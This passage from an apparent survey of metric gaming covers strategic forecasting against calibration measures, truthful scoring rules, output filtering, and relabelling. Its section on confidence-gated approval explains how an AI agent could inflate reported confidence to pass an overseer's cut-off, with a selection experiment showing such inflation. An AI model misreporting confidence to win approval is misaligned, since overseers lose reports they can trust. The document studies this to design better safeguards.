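The strategic forecaster also says 1/2 for the coin. If the coin lands heads, the forecaster balances that success with a failure by saying 1/2 again for the second event, which it knows will not happen. If the coin lands tails, the forecaster says 0 for the second event and 1/2 for the third, which it knows will happen. Each block therefore contains two forecasts of 1/2, and exactly one of those events happens.

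| Forecast | Honest: number made | Honest: came true | Strategic: number made | Strategic: came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 56 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 56 | 100% (56) |
| **Total calibration error** | **6** | | **0** | |
| **Total Brier score** | **25** | | **50** | |

The strategic forecaster's ECE is zero however the coins land. It achieves this by assigning a 50% probability to 100 events whose outcomes were certain, which makes its forecasts worse for anyone who has to act on them.

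The Brier score, the sum of the squared differences $(r_t - y_t)^2$, does penalize this strategy. A forecast of 1/2 adds 0.25 whatever the outcome, and a correct forecast of 0 or 1 adds nothing. The honest forecaster scores 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the strategic forecaster scores 200 × 0.25 = 50. Lower scores are better, so the honest forecaster now ranks ahead of the strategic one.

A small change to the example makes the gap under ECE much larger. Haghtalab and colleagues replace the fair coins with coins that all have slightly different chances of heads, between 1/4 and 3/4. The honest forecaster now predicts a different probability for each coin and misses by at least 1/4 each time, which gives a total error of at least 25 over 100 blocks. The strategic forecaster rounds every probability to 1/2, offsets the result as before, and still has an error of zero.

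These examples depend on a steady supply of events whose outcomes are certain, which few real forecasters have. But Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a result about the smooth calibration error, a measure intended to avoid the abrupt edges of bins. The result holds for any series of independent events with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1. The measure multiplies each difference $y_t - r_t$ by a weight $f(r_t)$ between −1 and 1, adds the products, and takes the largest total that any allowed choice of weights can produce. The weights of two forecasts can't differ by more than the forecasts themselves, so surpluses and shortfalls at nearby forecasts almost cancel.

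Over 10,000 flips of a fair coin, an honest forecaster says 0.5 every time and has an average smooth error of about 40, because the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about that much. A strategic forecaster says 0.5 for the first 5,000 flips and sees, say, 2,540 heads, a surplus of 40. It then says 0.52, which on average uses up 0.02 of the surplus per flip, until the total is back near zero after about 2,000 flips. The forecasts of 0.5 now have a surplus of 40, and the forecasts of 0.52 have a shortfall of 40. The weights given to these two forecasts can differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth error is about 0.8. The forecaster then starts again with the remaining flips.

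This strategy would backfire under ECE with exact values, which would count both groups in full and give a total of 80. It would work perfectly under binned ECE with a bin from 0.5 to 0.6. It also does very little harm, since a user who hears 0.52 instead of 0.5 will rarely decide differently. The harm from gaming therefore ranges widely, from forecasts that are slightly off to forecasts that conceal everything the forecaster knows.

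### Complete, sound and truthful measures

Haghtalab and colleagues classify calibration measures by whether they are complete, sound and truthful. A measure is complete if accurate forecasts have a small penalty. The penalty must be zero for a forecaster who predicts every outcome correctly with certainty, and must become negligible relative to $T$ for one who states the right probability for a long series of identical coin flips. A measure is sound if the penalty grows in proportion to $T$ both for a forecaster who is always certain and wrong and for one who states the wrong probability for identical coin flips. A measure is truthful if honest forecasts have the lowest expected penalty, exactly or to within a constant factor.

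All three matter, because a measure that gave everyone a penalty of zero would be perfectly truthful but useless. The table gives their results for forecasts made one after another. For measures that are not truthful, the last column compares the penalties on the worst series of events they found.

| Measure | Complete | Sound | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE; maximum swap regret | Yes | Yes | No: strategic 0, honest of order $T$ |
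| Smooth calibration error; distance from calibration; interval and Laplace-kernel calibration errors | Yes | Yes | No: strategic 0, honest of order $\sqrt{T}$ |
| U-calibration error | Yes | Yes | No: strategic constant, honest of order $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score | No | Yes | Exactly |
| Smooth calibration error plus $\sqrt{T}$ | No | Yes | Within a constant factor |
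| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Within a constant factor |

Proper scoring rules are truthful by definition, since the term means a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $r$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

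The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $r = p$.

The score is not complete because no forecaster can avoid the second term, which measures how unpredictable the event is. On $T$ fair coins, the best possible forecasts have a penalty of $T/4$, which stays at 0.25 per forecast however long the series is. The Brier score alone is also not enough to establish whether a forecaster is calibrated. Someone who says 0.5 for fair coins averages 0.25 per forecast, and so does someone who says 0.5 for events that happen 90% of the time, although the second forecaster is off by 40 percentage points. ECE would be close to 0 for the first and about 0.4 for the second.

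That limits anyone who wants to check whether stated probabilities can be taken at face value. It matters less for ranking systems on the same test, because the unavoidable part is the same for every system and cancels out.

One entry in the table uses a trick, adding $\sqrt{T}$ to every forecaster's smooth calibration error. An honest forecaster's error is never more than about $\sqrt{T}$, so after the addition a strategic forecaster has little to gain in relative terms. But a forecaster who foresees every outcome also gets a penalty of $\sqrt{T}$, which violates completeness.

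### Scoring a random part of the forecasts

The measure that Haghtalab and colleagues propose, the subsampled smooth calibration error, changes which forecasts count. It takes a random subset $S$ of the forecasts, in which each has an even chance of inclusion, computes the smooth calibration error on that subset alone, and averages the result over all possible subsets:

$$\text{SSCE} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\,\max_{f}\sum_{t \in S} f(r_t)\,(y_t - r_t)\right]$$

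In the three-event example, the strategic forecaster relies on pairing each coin flip with a known event that cancels it. A random subset often includes one member of a pair without the other, and the forecaster cannot make the events cancel in every subset.

For the 100 blocks without subsampling, the honest forecaster's expected error is about 4.0 and the strategic forecaster's is 0. With subsampling, each coin flip adds 1/2, −1/2 or nothing to the honest forecaster's total, depending on how it lands and whether it is in the subset. The strategic forecaster has twice as many forecasts of 1/2, and each moves its total up or down by 1/4 around an average of zero. One honest contribution has the same distribution as two strategic ones, so both forecasters have the same expected error, about 2.8, and the strategic forecaster gains nothing from its 100 worthless forecasts.

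In general, Haghtalab and colleagues prove only that the honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable one. The proof compares both penalties with the total uncertainty of the events, $\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant times roughly the square root of this total, and every strategy's is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. These constants give little reassurance, since the one in the upper bound is above 250. They probably reflect the method of proof more than the measure, but the theorem does not rule out moderate gains from strategic forecasting.

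The guarantee also assumes that forecasts do not influence events. In a counterexample from Haghtalab and colleagues, the first event is a coin flip. If the forecaster gives it a probability of 0, none of the later events happens. Otherwise, the later events are all coin flips too. Saying 0 throughout has a far lower expected penalty than honest forecasting, because the first forecast makes the later events predictable. They call this case highly contrived, but a milder version could occur if a forecast of a bank's failure affected whether its customers withdrew their money.

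### Exact truthfulness for forecasts scored together

Most tests of AI systems ask each question independently and score the answers in one batch, so the system sees no outcomes between forecasts. For this setting, Hartline and colleagues found a calibration measure that is complete, sound and exactly truthful.

Their starting point is the squared form of binned ECE, which divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin:

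$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|B_i|}\left(\sum_{t \in B_i}(r_t - y_t)\right)^2$$

Pooling forecasts improves the expected score because of that division. Suppose 100 events all have close to even chances, and an honest forecaster's forecasts fall into ten bins of ten. Chance contributes about 0.025 to the expected score. If the forecaster moves all the forecasts into one bin, chance contributes about 0.0025, a tenth as much.

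Hartline and colleagues remove the division by bin size and divide every squared total by $T^2$ instead. Because the events are independent, their variances simply add up, so the contribution from chance is now the same for every way of sorting the forecasts into bins. In the example it is about 0.0025 for ten bins or one. The expected score becomes

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_i\left(\sum_{t \in B_i}(r_t - p_t)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t)$$

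The second term does not depend on the forecasts, and honest forecasts make the first term zero. No other forecasts can do better.

Their main measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, uses two bins, one on each side of a boundary $b$, and averages the score over all positions of $b$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t < b}(r_t - y_t)\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t \ge b}(r_t - y_t)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

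Averaging removes any fixed bin edge that a forecaster could aim for, and a small change in a forecast changes the score only slightly.

The measure removes the reward for pooling but penalizes it only slightly. When true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the formula gives an expected score of about $0.241/T$ for honest forecasts and $0.25/T$ for always forecasting 0.5. The constant forecaster does about 4% worse than the honest one, whereas under ECE it did far better. This is inherent in measuring calibration, since a forecaster who always states the correct average is calibrated. A test meant to reward informative forecasts still needs the Brier score or something like it.

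Exact truthfulness also does not extend to forecasts made one after another. The strategic forecaster in the three-event example has a surplus of zero at each of its three values, so its two-bin error is zero wherever the boundary falls. The honest forecaster, with 56 heads, scores $36/300^2$, or 0.0004. Which measure resists gaming therefore depends on whether the system sees earlier outcomes before making later forecasts.

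Lu and colleagues extend the result to questions with more than two possible answers. They score the probability given to each answer separately, using the undivided squared error, and average the scores. They prove that this method is truthful as long as the choice of bins does not depend on the outcomes. The choice may depend on the forecasts, for example by putting equal numbers of them in each bin. If the grader drew the bins after seeing the outcomes, it could group surpluses with shortfalls and make almost any set of forecasts look calibrated.

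Many tests with several classes score only the system's top answer and its confidence in that answer. Lu and colleagues show that squared error alone can reward dishonest reports here, because the system also chooses which answer to put on top. Suppose a question has three options with true probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. Honestly naming the first with 50% confidence has an expected squared error of 0.25. Naming the third with 34% confidence has an expected error of only about 0.12, because that answer is almost certainly wrong and the low confidence is close to that outcome. Their correction adds the share of top answers that are wrong. The expected score, where lower is better, is then 0.75 for the honest report and about 1.11 for the misleading one.

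They also tested how the number of bins affects rankings. They scored versions of one small image classifier, trained on different parts of a 100-class photograph dataset, with 5 bins and with 2,000. The change reversed the relation between calibration and predictive quality under the usual confidence error, but left it broadly the same under the truthful measures. The experiment covers one architecture and one dataset, and nobody was gaming the score, but it suggests that a developer who is free to choose the number of bins may be able to choose which model looks better calibrated.

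### Approving actions by reported confidence

Reported confidence can also determine what a system is allowed to do. For example, an operator might let a coding agent make a change without review if the agent reports more than 90% confidence in it. Unlike an abstention threshold, which the system applies to its own estimate, this cut-off applies to a number the system reports to someone else. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies the incentives that such cut-offs create.

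In their model, an agent chooses an action with a true success probability $p$ and reports a confidence $r$. Its overseer approves the action with probability $g(r)$. The agent's payoff combines the Brier score with a reward $R$ that it receives only if the overseer approves. Leaving out the part of the Brier score that the agent cannot affect, the payoff is

$$V(r) = -w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,g(r)\,R$$

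where the weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set the importance of calibration and of acting autonomously.

With a sharp cut-off $c$, an honest agent whose $p$ is below $c$ gets no approval. If it reports $c$ instead, it loses $w_C(c-p)^2$ and gains $w_A R$. Inflating the report therefore pays when

$$w_A R > w_C\,(c-p)^2$$

Suppose $w_A R / w_C$ is 0.04 and the cut-off is 0.9. The agent then does best to report 0.9 on every task where its true chance of success is between 0.7 and 0.9. Below 0.7, the penalty for reporting 0.9 is larger than the reward for approval.

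A gradual approval rule does not solve the problem, because the best report still exceeds $p$ by about $w_A R/(2w_C)$ times the slope of the rule. Even if the chance of approval equals the reported confidence, the agent in this example gains by adding 2 points to each report. Honest reporting is optimal only if the rule ignores the report, and such a rule provides no safeguard.

The trilemma states that no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success and always act without asking, if that chance sometimes falls below the cut-off. On a task where it does, an agent that meets the first two conditions reports a chance below the cut-off, and the overseer withholds approval. This is close to a restatement of what a cut-off is for. Under a sharp cut-off, an agent can meet any two of the conditions by accepting some refusals, by inflating its confidence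 or, if easier actions are available, by choosing those. The inequality above is more informative because it shows when inflating confidence is the most profitable of these options.

The overseer can anticipate the inflation and raise the cut-off to offset it. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success and knows that $w_A R/w_C$ is 0.04. With a cut-off of 90%, agents whose true chance of success is at least 70% will report 90% or more, and the others will not. The right actions then go ahead, even though many of the reports are false. This works only if the reward is the same for every task and there is room to raise the cut-off. An overseer who wants at least a 90% chance of success would need a cut-off of 110%. Even with a cut-off of 100%, the agent would claim certainty whenever its true chance was 80% or more.

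These results rely on several assumptions. The agent knows its chance of success exactly, and the overseer does not. The overseer fixes the approval rule in advance, and a higher report never reduces the chance of approval. A proper scoring rule applies to every report, including reports about actions the overseer blocks. This last assumption is hard to meet, because nobody can tell whether a blocked action would have succeeded without testing it separately.

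The definition of calibration matters even more. Lovén and colleagues require the report to equal the true probability on each task, which is much stricter than requiring a low ECE. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have 75%, and the cut-off is 80%. An agent that reports 85% every time is calibrated in the ordinary sense, since 85% of its actions succeed, and an operator auditing it with ECE would find nothing wrong. Yet it gets approval for every task, including the half that should have gone to a person. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility result does not hold under the ordinary definition. They argue that the stricter one is appropriate because the cut-off is supposed to separate individual decisions, and a constant report defeats that purpose.

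Ordinary inflation, where actions succeed less often than the reports imply, can be detected, but only after many observations. By the bound Lovén and colleagues use, with at most a 5% risk of either a false alarm or a missed detection, about 600 observations are enough to detect reports that are 10 points too high, and about 60,000 are enough for reports that are 1 point too high.

They propose two solutions. In the first, the agent commits in advance to passing doubtful tasks to a competent person or system, and some mechanism enforces the commitment. In the second, a separate critic with no stake in approval reports the confidence. The critic must estimate the agent's chance of success about as well as the agent can, and any noise in its estimates will let through some tasks just below the cut-off. Both proposals replace the original problem with a new one, but the second at least removes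 the motive to inflate confidence.

### From ideal forecasters to trained models

The proofs about calibration measures assume that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. No trained model knows them, but the results also apply to a forecaster's own estimates if "honest" means reporting those estimates. A model needs more knowledge to gain from some dishonest strategies than from others.

Pooling is a more realistic threat to benchmarks than offsetting past luck. Offsetting requires a model to receive outcomes between forecasts and to have later events whose probabilities it can estimate well, and a model that answers separate benchmark questions meets neither condition. Pooling requires only a rough estimate of average accuracy, and a developer can do it without retraining the model. If a model answers about 60% of a benchmark correctly, a developer can replace all its stated confidences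 with 60% and bring the calibration error close to zero. The answers stay the same, but the confidences no longer help users tell which ones to trust.

Lovén and colleagues describe their model as a simplified account of the incentives in training, not a claim that a system knows $p$ and decides to misreport it. They prove that if a system's reports vary randomly around the true probability and training reinforces whatever earns a higher payoff, training pushes the average report upwards, even from perfect calibration. This happens because reports that are too high and too low by the same amount lose equally on the Brier score, but the high ones win approval more often.

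The proof requires symmetric, unbounded random variation, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. This difference matters. Lovén and colleagues give examples with bounded reports where calibration is a stationary point of training at one particular weight on autonomy, and where training pushes reports downwards at lower weights. With a sharp cut-off, a training method that makes only small adjustments may also remain at the honest report, because a slight exaggeration that doesn't reach the cut-off only lowers the payoff. For other cases, they assume that training finds approximately the best payoff, which they describe as empirically supported but not proved in general.

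Their experiment tests selection instead of training. They had the open model Qwen-2.5-7B answer 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks up to 32 times each, and measured its confidence in each answer as the average probability it gave to the answer's words. A program with access to the correct answers then picked the output with the highest payoff. When the payoff did not reward passing the cut-off, choosing among 32 outputs halved the average squared error compared with taking one. With a large reward for passing, the error was 41% higher than with no such reward.

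The chosen outputs also clustered just above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, on tasks where the model's true success rate was lower than that, 66% of the selected outputs had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Picking outputs at random did not produce the cluster, and two other open models showed the same pattern. The results confirm that this payoff favours inflated confidence and that a model's ordinary outputs vary enough for selection to find it. However, the experiment never changed the model's parameters, so it provides no evidence that a model trained on such a payoff would learn to inflate its confidence.

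## Theory: dropping, relabelling and substituting outputs

Many AI products discard some outputs before anyone sees them. An AI code reviewer, for example, may draft 100 comments on possible bugs and then delete the doubtful ones. If the developer computes the error rate from the remaining comments, a stricter filter can lower that rate without the system finding more bugs.

### The kept-output denominator

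Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a preprint on AI code review, writes the reported error rate in a form that makes the filter visible. Let $K(\pi)$ be the set of outputs that a filter $\pi$ keeps, and let $e(x)$ be 1 if output $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The reported rate is

$$\hat{\epsilon}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{x \in K(\pi)} e(x)}{|K(\pi)|}$$

The filter determines both the numerator and the denominator, so changing it changes which outputs the rate describes.

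Suppose 70 of the reviewer's 100 comments identify real bugs and 30 are false alarms. The system is right in 38 of the 40 comments in which it has high confidence, 21 of the 30 with medium confidence, and 11 of the 30 with low confidence.

| Comments kept | Real bugs shown | False alarms shown | Reported error rate | Real bugs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 30.0% | 0 |
| High and medium confidence (70) | 59 | 11 | 15.7% | 11 |
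| High confidence only (40) | 38 | 2 | 5.0% | 32 |

The strictest filter cuts the error rate to 5%, a sixth of what it was, but also deletes nearly half of the real bugs. A reader who sees only the error rate can't tell that those bugs were deleted.

As with abstentions, random deletions would on average leave the rate unchanged, so the lower rate reflects a real ability to spot doubtful comments. Users may still be worse off. Kwon compares the error rate with a total penalty that counts both the wrong outputs kept and the right ones dropped. If a false alarm and a missed bug each carry a penalty of 1, the totals for the three filters are 30, 22 and 34, so the middle one is best. If the penalty for a missed bug is 5, the totals are 30, 66 and 162, and it is best to delete nothing.

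According to the filter instructions Kwon quotes from a production code-review tool, removing a correct comment "silently destroys a real finding". The tool is therefore biased towards keeping comments, but it does not list or count the ones it removes. Kwon's own pipeline must re-examine its deletions before it marks a run as complete.

The preprint's experiment is much weaker than its formula. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran each version of the reviewer three times per file. One two-pass version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for a single pass. Treating the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, but runs on the same file tended to succeed or fail together. Comparing files instead of runs gives 0.0625, and Kwon reports no significant difference in any of the four main comparisons.

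The experiment's comparison also depends on whether runs with no output are counted. A rival tool found the defect in 9 of its 24 runs (37.5%) but returned nothing in 7 of them. Excluding those 7 raises its score to 9 of 17 (52.9%). One of Kwon's two-pass versions scored 18 of 24 (75%), which is twice the rival's first score but about 1.4 times its second.

### Risk-coverage curves

The usual remedy is to report the error rate together with coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two for a system that may reject some inputs. Let $f(X)$ be its answer to an input $X$, $g(X)$ the probability that it gives that answer instead of rejecting the input, and $\ell$ the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

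$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer. Plotting the risk at every level of coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. The code reviewer's curve passes through a risk of 30% at full coverage, 15.7% at 70% and 5% at 40%. Chow's reject rule picks out one point on such a curve, according to the losses from errors and rejections.

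El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything. They ask how much coverage it can keep while guaranteeing no errors. In their simplest setting, one rule in a finite list of candidates is always right, and the system answers only when all the rules that fit its training examples agree.

Suppose a machine has to learn the maximum permitted length of a part in whole millimetres. Its training examples show that 40 mm is acceptable and 45 mm is too long, so the limit could be anything from 40 to 44 mm. The machine accepts parts up to 40 mm, rejects parts of 45 mm or more, and declines to judge those in between. More examples narrow the gap, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of declined cases shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

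This guarantee fails for some infinite sets of rules. Even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line or flat surface, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case where any system that guarantees zero errors must reject every input.

Later researchers developed methods that keep the risk on accepted outputs below a target with high probability. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that early versions apply to a single target fixed in advance. If a developer tries many targets and publishes the best result, the guarantee no longer holds unless the method corrects for the search.

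### Averaging over every cut-off

Even when developers report coverage, they can choose the confidence cut-off at which their system looks best. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing methods across all cut-offs. The most common measure that does this, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), averages the risk over all levels of coverage. The paper shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, because it divides errors by the number of outputs kept. If the system keeps only its most confident output and that output is wrong, the risk is 100%.

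Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of wrong kept outputs by the number of all outputs, including rejected ones, and call the result the generalized risk. The AUGRC averages this risk over all levels of coverage, giving the average rate of errors that get past the filter. The table compares the measures for two systems that each produce ten outputs, ranked from most to least confident.

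| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong outputs | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a right output outranks a wrong one | 50% | 43% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.110 | 0.180 |

System A is more accurate than system B and slightly better at ranking its errors below its correct outputs. B still has the better AURC because A has one error at the top of its ranking, but A has the better AUGRC.

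Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. The rankings under each measure were stable when they resampled each test set 500 times, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images. On one dataset, AURC ranked a method that was more accurate and had better-ordered confidence below a weaker one. Most of the difference came from a few confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A developer scored by AURC could probably gain a lot if a handful of such images were removed.

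AUGRC has to average over the whole range of cut-offs, because a system that rejects everything has a generalized risk of zero at any one cut-off. For an individual user, such as a patient whose scan a system has just classified, Traub and colleagues recommend the ordinary risk instead of AUGRC. The ordinary risk is how often the system's accepted results are wrong at the hospital's actual cut-off.

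### Scores without a denominator

Hospitals face the same incentive when regulators publish their patients' death rates. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) cites Dranove and colleagues (2003), who found that publishing these rates in New York led hospitals to select healthier patients and harmed severely ill ones. Wang and colleagues model a hospital that chooses whom to treat and is rewarded only for its score.

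Suppose surgery raises one patient's chance of survival from 95% to 97%, a second patient's from 60% to 85% and a third's from 20% to 50%. A hospital scored on average survival among treated patients does best to operate only on the first, who needs it least. If a regulator instead scores the hospital on the average gain in survival chance among treated patients, it does best to treat only the third, whose gain of 30 points is the largest. If the regulator adds up the gains, the hospital does best to treat all three, for a total of 57 points.

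Removing the denominator works because treating another patient who benefits can no longer lower the score. The same is true for the code reviewer if it earns one point for each real bug it shows and loses one for each false alarm. The three filters would then score 40, 48 and 36, and removing a real bug from the output would always lower the score by one point. The hospital version is harder to apply because the regulator needs a good estimate of what would have happened without treatment. Wang and colleagues show that the score can still create bad incentives if the hospital knows more about its patients than the regulator does.

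### Moving an item between groups

A developer can also raise reported averages without dropping any outputs. For example, it could report a coding agent's success rate separately for standard and hard tasks, with three tasks in each group, and then reclassify the most difficult standard task as hard.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90%, 80%, 60% (average 76.7%) | 40%, 30%, 20% (average 30.0%) | 53.3% |
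| After | 90%, 80% (average 85.0%) | 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% (average 37.5%) | 53.3% |

Both averages rise, although the agent performs the same on every task. This happens whenever the item that moves scores below the average of the group it leaves and above the average of the group it joins.

The effect is known as the Will Rogers phenomenon. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* traces the name to a joke by the American humorist Will Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Feinstein and colleagues named the effect in their work on lung cancer. When surgeons and pathologists examine more lymph nodes, they find hidden spread in some patients and reclassify them to a more advanced stage. These patients tend to be sicker than the others in their old group and healthier than those in their new one, so average survival improves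 in both.

The phenomenon can produce misleading evidence in favour of a performance measure. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* discusses a standard that judges lung cancer surgery by how thoroughly the lymph nodes were examined. More thorough examination would raise survival at each stage even if no patient benefited, and supporters could then cite the higher survival to justify the standard.

The simplest check is to pool the groups. *Using relative survival measures for cross-sectional and longitudinal benchmarks* notes that this kind of relabelling does not affect overall survival. It does not change the agent's 53.3% average either. *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 patients with colorectal cancer, found that survival rose with the number of nodes examined, both within stages and in the whole population. Relabelling alone would not produce the rise in the whole population. The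 check requires the pool to contain the same items before and after, so it fails if a developer removes some tasks while regrouping others.

New groupings can also be better than old ones. In *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*, new staging rules moved 11.9% of patients to a different stage and artificially changed survival rates for early-stage disease, but the new rules also predicted patients' outcomes better than the old ones. A benchmark's makers could have good reasons to regroup its tasks, but they would need to regroup older systems' results in the same way before comparing them with those of new systems.

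### Substituting a version that scores lower

Another way to improve a score is to change an output's form while keeping its substance. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* for platforms that recommend content. An auditor uses a detector to score content for harm from 0 to 1, and approves the platform if the average score of what users see does not exceed a set limit. The platform can lower that average by showing the same harmful video with a different caption or thumbnail, or the same harmful post in other words.

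Let $x_v$ be the share of recommendations that go to version $v$, $m(v)$ its detector score, and $h(v)$ 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The measured score and the true harmful exposure are

$$M(x) = \sum_v x_v\,m(v), \qquad H(x) = \sum_v x_v\,h(v)$$

The auditor publishes rules for deciding which versions are equivalent. The rules specify which changes to consider, which features must stay the same, and how confident the auditor must be that two versions mean the same thing. Versions linked by pairs that the auditor accepts as equivalent form a semantic class. For example, four sentences from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, express hatred of women with different verbs and form one class.

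A metric has manipulation invariance if it gives the same score to any two strategies that show each class equally often. Scoring versions directly fails this condition as soon as two versions in a class have different scores. Burnat and Davidson's repair gives every version the highest score in its class:

$$\text{Env}(m)(v) = \max_{u \text{ in the class of } v} m(u)$$

They prove that this is the smallest repair that gives all versions in a class the same score and never lowers a detector score. If the shared score can't be lower than any version's own score, it must be at least as high as the largest of them.

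The repair also limits harmful exposure. If every harmful version has a score of at least $\alpha$, harmful exposure of $H$ adds at least $\alpha H$ to the measured score. A platform within a budget of $\tau$ must then satisfy

$$H(x) \le \frac{\tau}{\alpha}$$

Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with an invented catalogue of four harmless items, which score between 0.05 and 0.14, and three harmful classes with two versions each.

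| Harmful class | Original version | Altered version | Repaired score of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| H2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| H3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

With a budget of 0.20 and direct scoring, the platform can show only the altered version of H1. Its measured score is 0.15, so it passes, although everything it shows is harmful. The lowest harmful score is 0.10, which caps harmful exposure at 0.20/0.10 = 2.0. This cap has no effect, because harmful exposure can never exceed 1. After the repair, the lowest harmful score is 0.85 and the cap is 0.20/0.85, or about 0.235.

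Burnat and Davidson also try giving each version the average score of its class. The table shows what a platform would do under each rule if it maximized its own benefit, such as viewing time.

| Scoring rule | Cap on harmful exposure | Actual harmful exposure | Benefit to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0 (vacuous) | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| Class average | 0.421 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Class maximum | 0.235 | 0.074 | 0.672 |

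A platform that wanted to maximize harm under the repaired metric could reach 0.1875 by combining H2 with the lowest-scoring harmless item. This is within the cap, which holds regardless of the platform's motives.

The class average comes close to the maximum in this example, but it would be easier to exploit if the platform could add versions. Eight more altered versions of H2, each scoring 0.10, would lower that class's average from 0.475 to 0.175 but leave its maximum at 0.85. The platform could then show only H2 and pass under the average.

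In 500 randomly generated catalogues, harmful exposure averaged 100% under direct scoring and 11.6% under the repaired metric. This is weak evidence about real platforms, because Burnat and Davidson built each catalogue so that every harmful item had a low-scoring version that was slightly more profitable.

### Who decides which versions are equivalent

The cap can depend on a single judgement about equivalence. In a smaller example, Burnat and Davidson raise the confidence needed to accept a pair as equivalent from 0.70 to 0.90, which separates the two versions of H2. The altered version then keeps its own score of 0.10, and $\alpha$ falls from 0.85 to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, the cap would rise from 0.235 back to 2.0.

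Accepting too many pairs as equivalent also causes errors. A chain of small changes in wording might lead from a harmless complaint to a threat, with each step looking equivalent to the last. If such mistakes affect at most a share $\bar{\eta}$ of what the platform shows, the cap becomes $\tau/\alpha + \bar{\eta}$. In Burnat and Davidson's example, with $\alpha = 0.90$ and a budget of 0.20, an error bound of 18% for every version raises the cap from 0.222 to 0.402.

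A low average error rate does not justify a small $\bar{\eta}$. If the auditor has wrongly labelled one version in 100 as harmless, the platform can show that version to everyone. Burnat and Davidson therefore want at least three people to judge each version separately, but they have not tried this procedure on a real audit.

The people who make these judgements may have their own interests. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model evaluators as self-interested parties whose aims can differ from society's. One of their examples is grade inflation, where students get higher marks and the university may get better teaching evaluations and larger donations, so neither has much reason to object. Similarly, an auditor who depends on a platform for business could agree to separate disputed pairs, which would let low-scoring versions keep their scores. Burnat and Davidson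 ask auditors to publish their rules and show how the results change under a stricter threshold, which would expose a convenient choice but not prevent it.

### What over-scoring costs

Giving every version the highest score in its class also spreads the detector's false alarms. If a detector wrongly scores one version of a breast cancer awareness video at 0.90, every other version gets 0.90 too. With a budget of 0.20, the video can then make up at most 12.5% of what the platform shows if the remaining content scores 0.10.

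The risk of a false alarm grows with the size of the class. If each version of a harmless item has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a class of 20 versions has a 33% chance of at least one. The synthetic catalogues cannot show this increase in risk, because every harmless item in them has only one version. The fall in the platform's benefit from 0.820 to 0.672 comes entirely from a reduction in the harmful content it shows.

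The repair can also remove a reason to make content safer. If the auditor treats a blurred thumbnail as equivalent to the original, the platform cannot lower its score by blurring it, even if blurring spares some viewers distress. Treating the two versions as different restores that incentive, but it also lets the platform lower its score by blurring thumbnails when doing so does not reduce harm.

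If the detector misses every version of a harmful item, the repair does not help. Burnat and Davidson give the example of a class whose highest score is 0.05, which raises the cap to 4 at a budget of 0.20. They advise auditors to report such classes separately as uncertified until the detector improves.

### What the model leaves out

Burnat and Davidson explicitly exclude bargaining over the audit rules, false labels for harmful content, attacks on the detector, manipulation by users, sampling error and movement of content between platforms. They also exclude new versions created by changes that the published rules do not cover. The guarantee therefore covers only one narrow kind of gaming, and a platform prevented from using it could turn to another.

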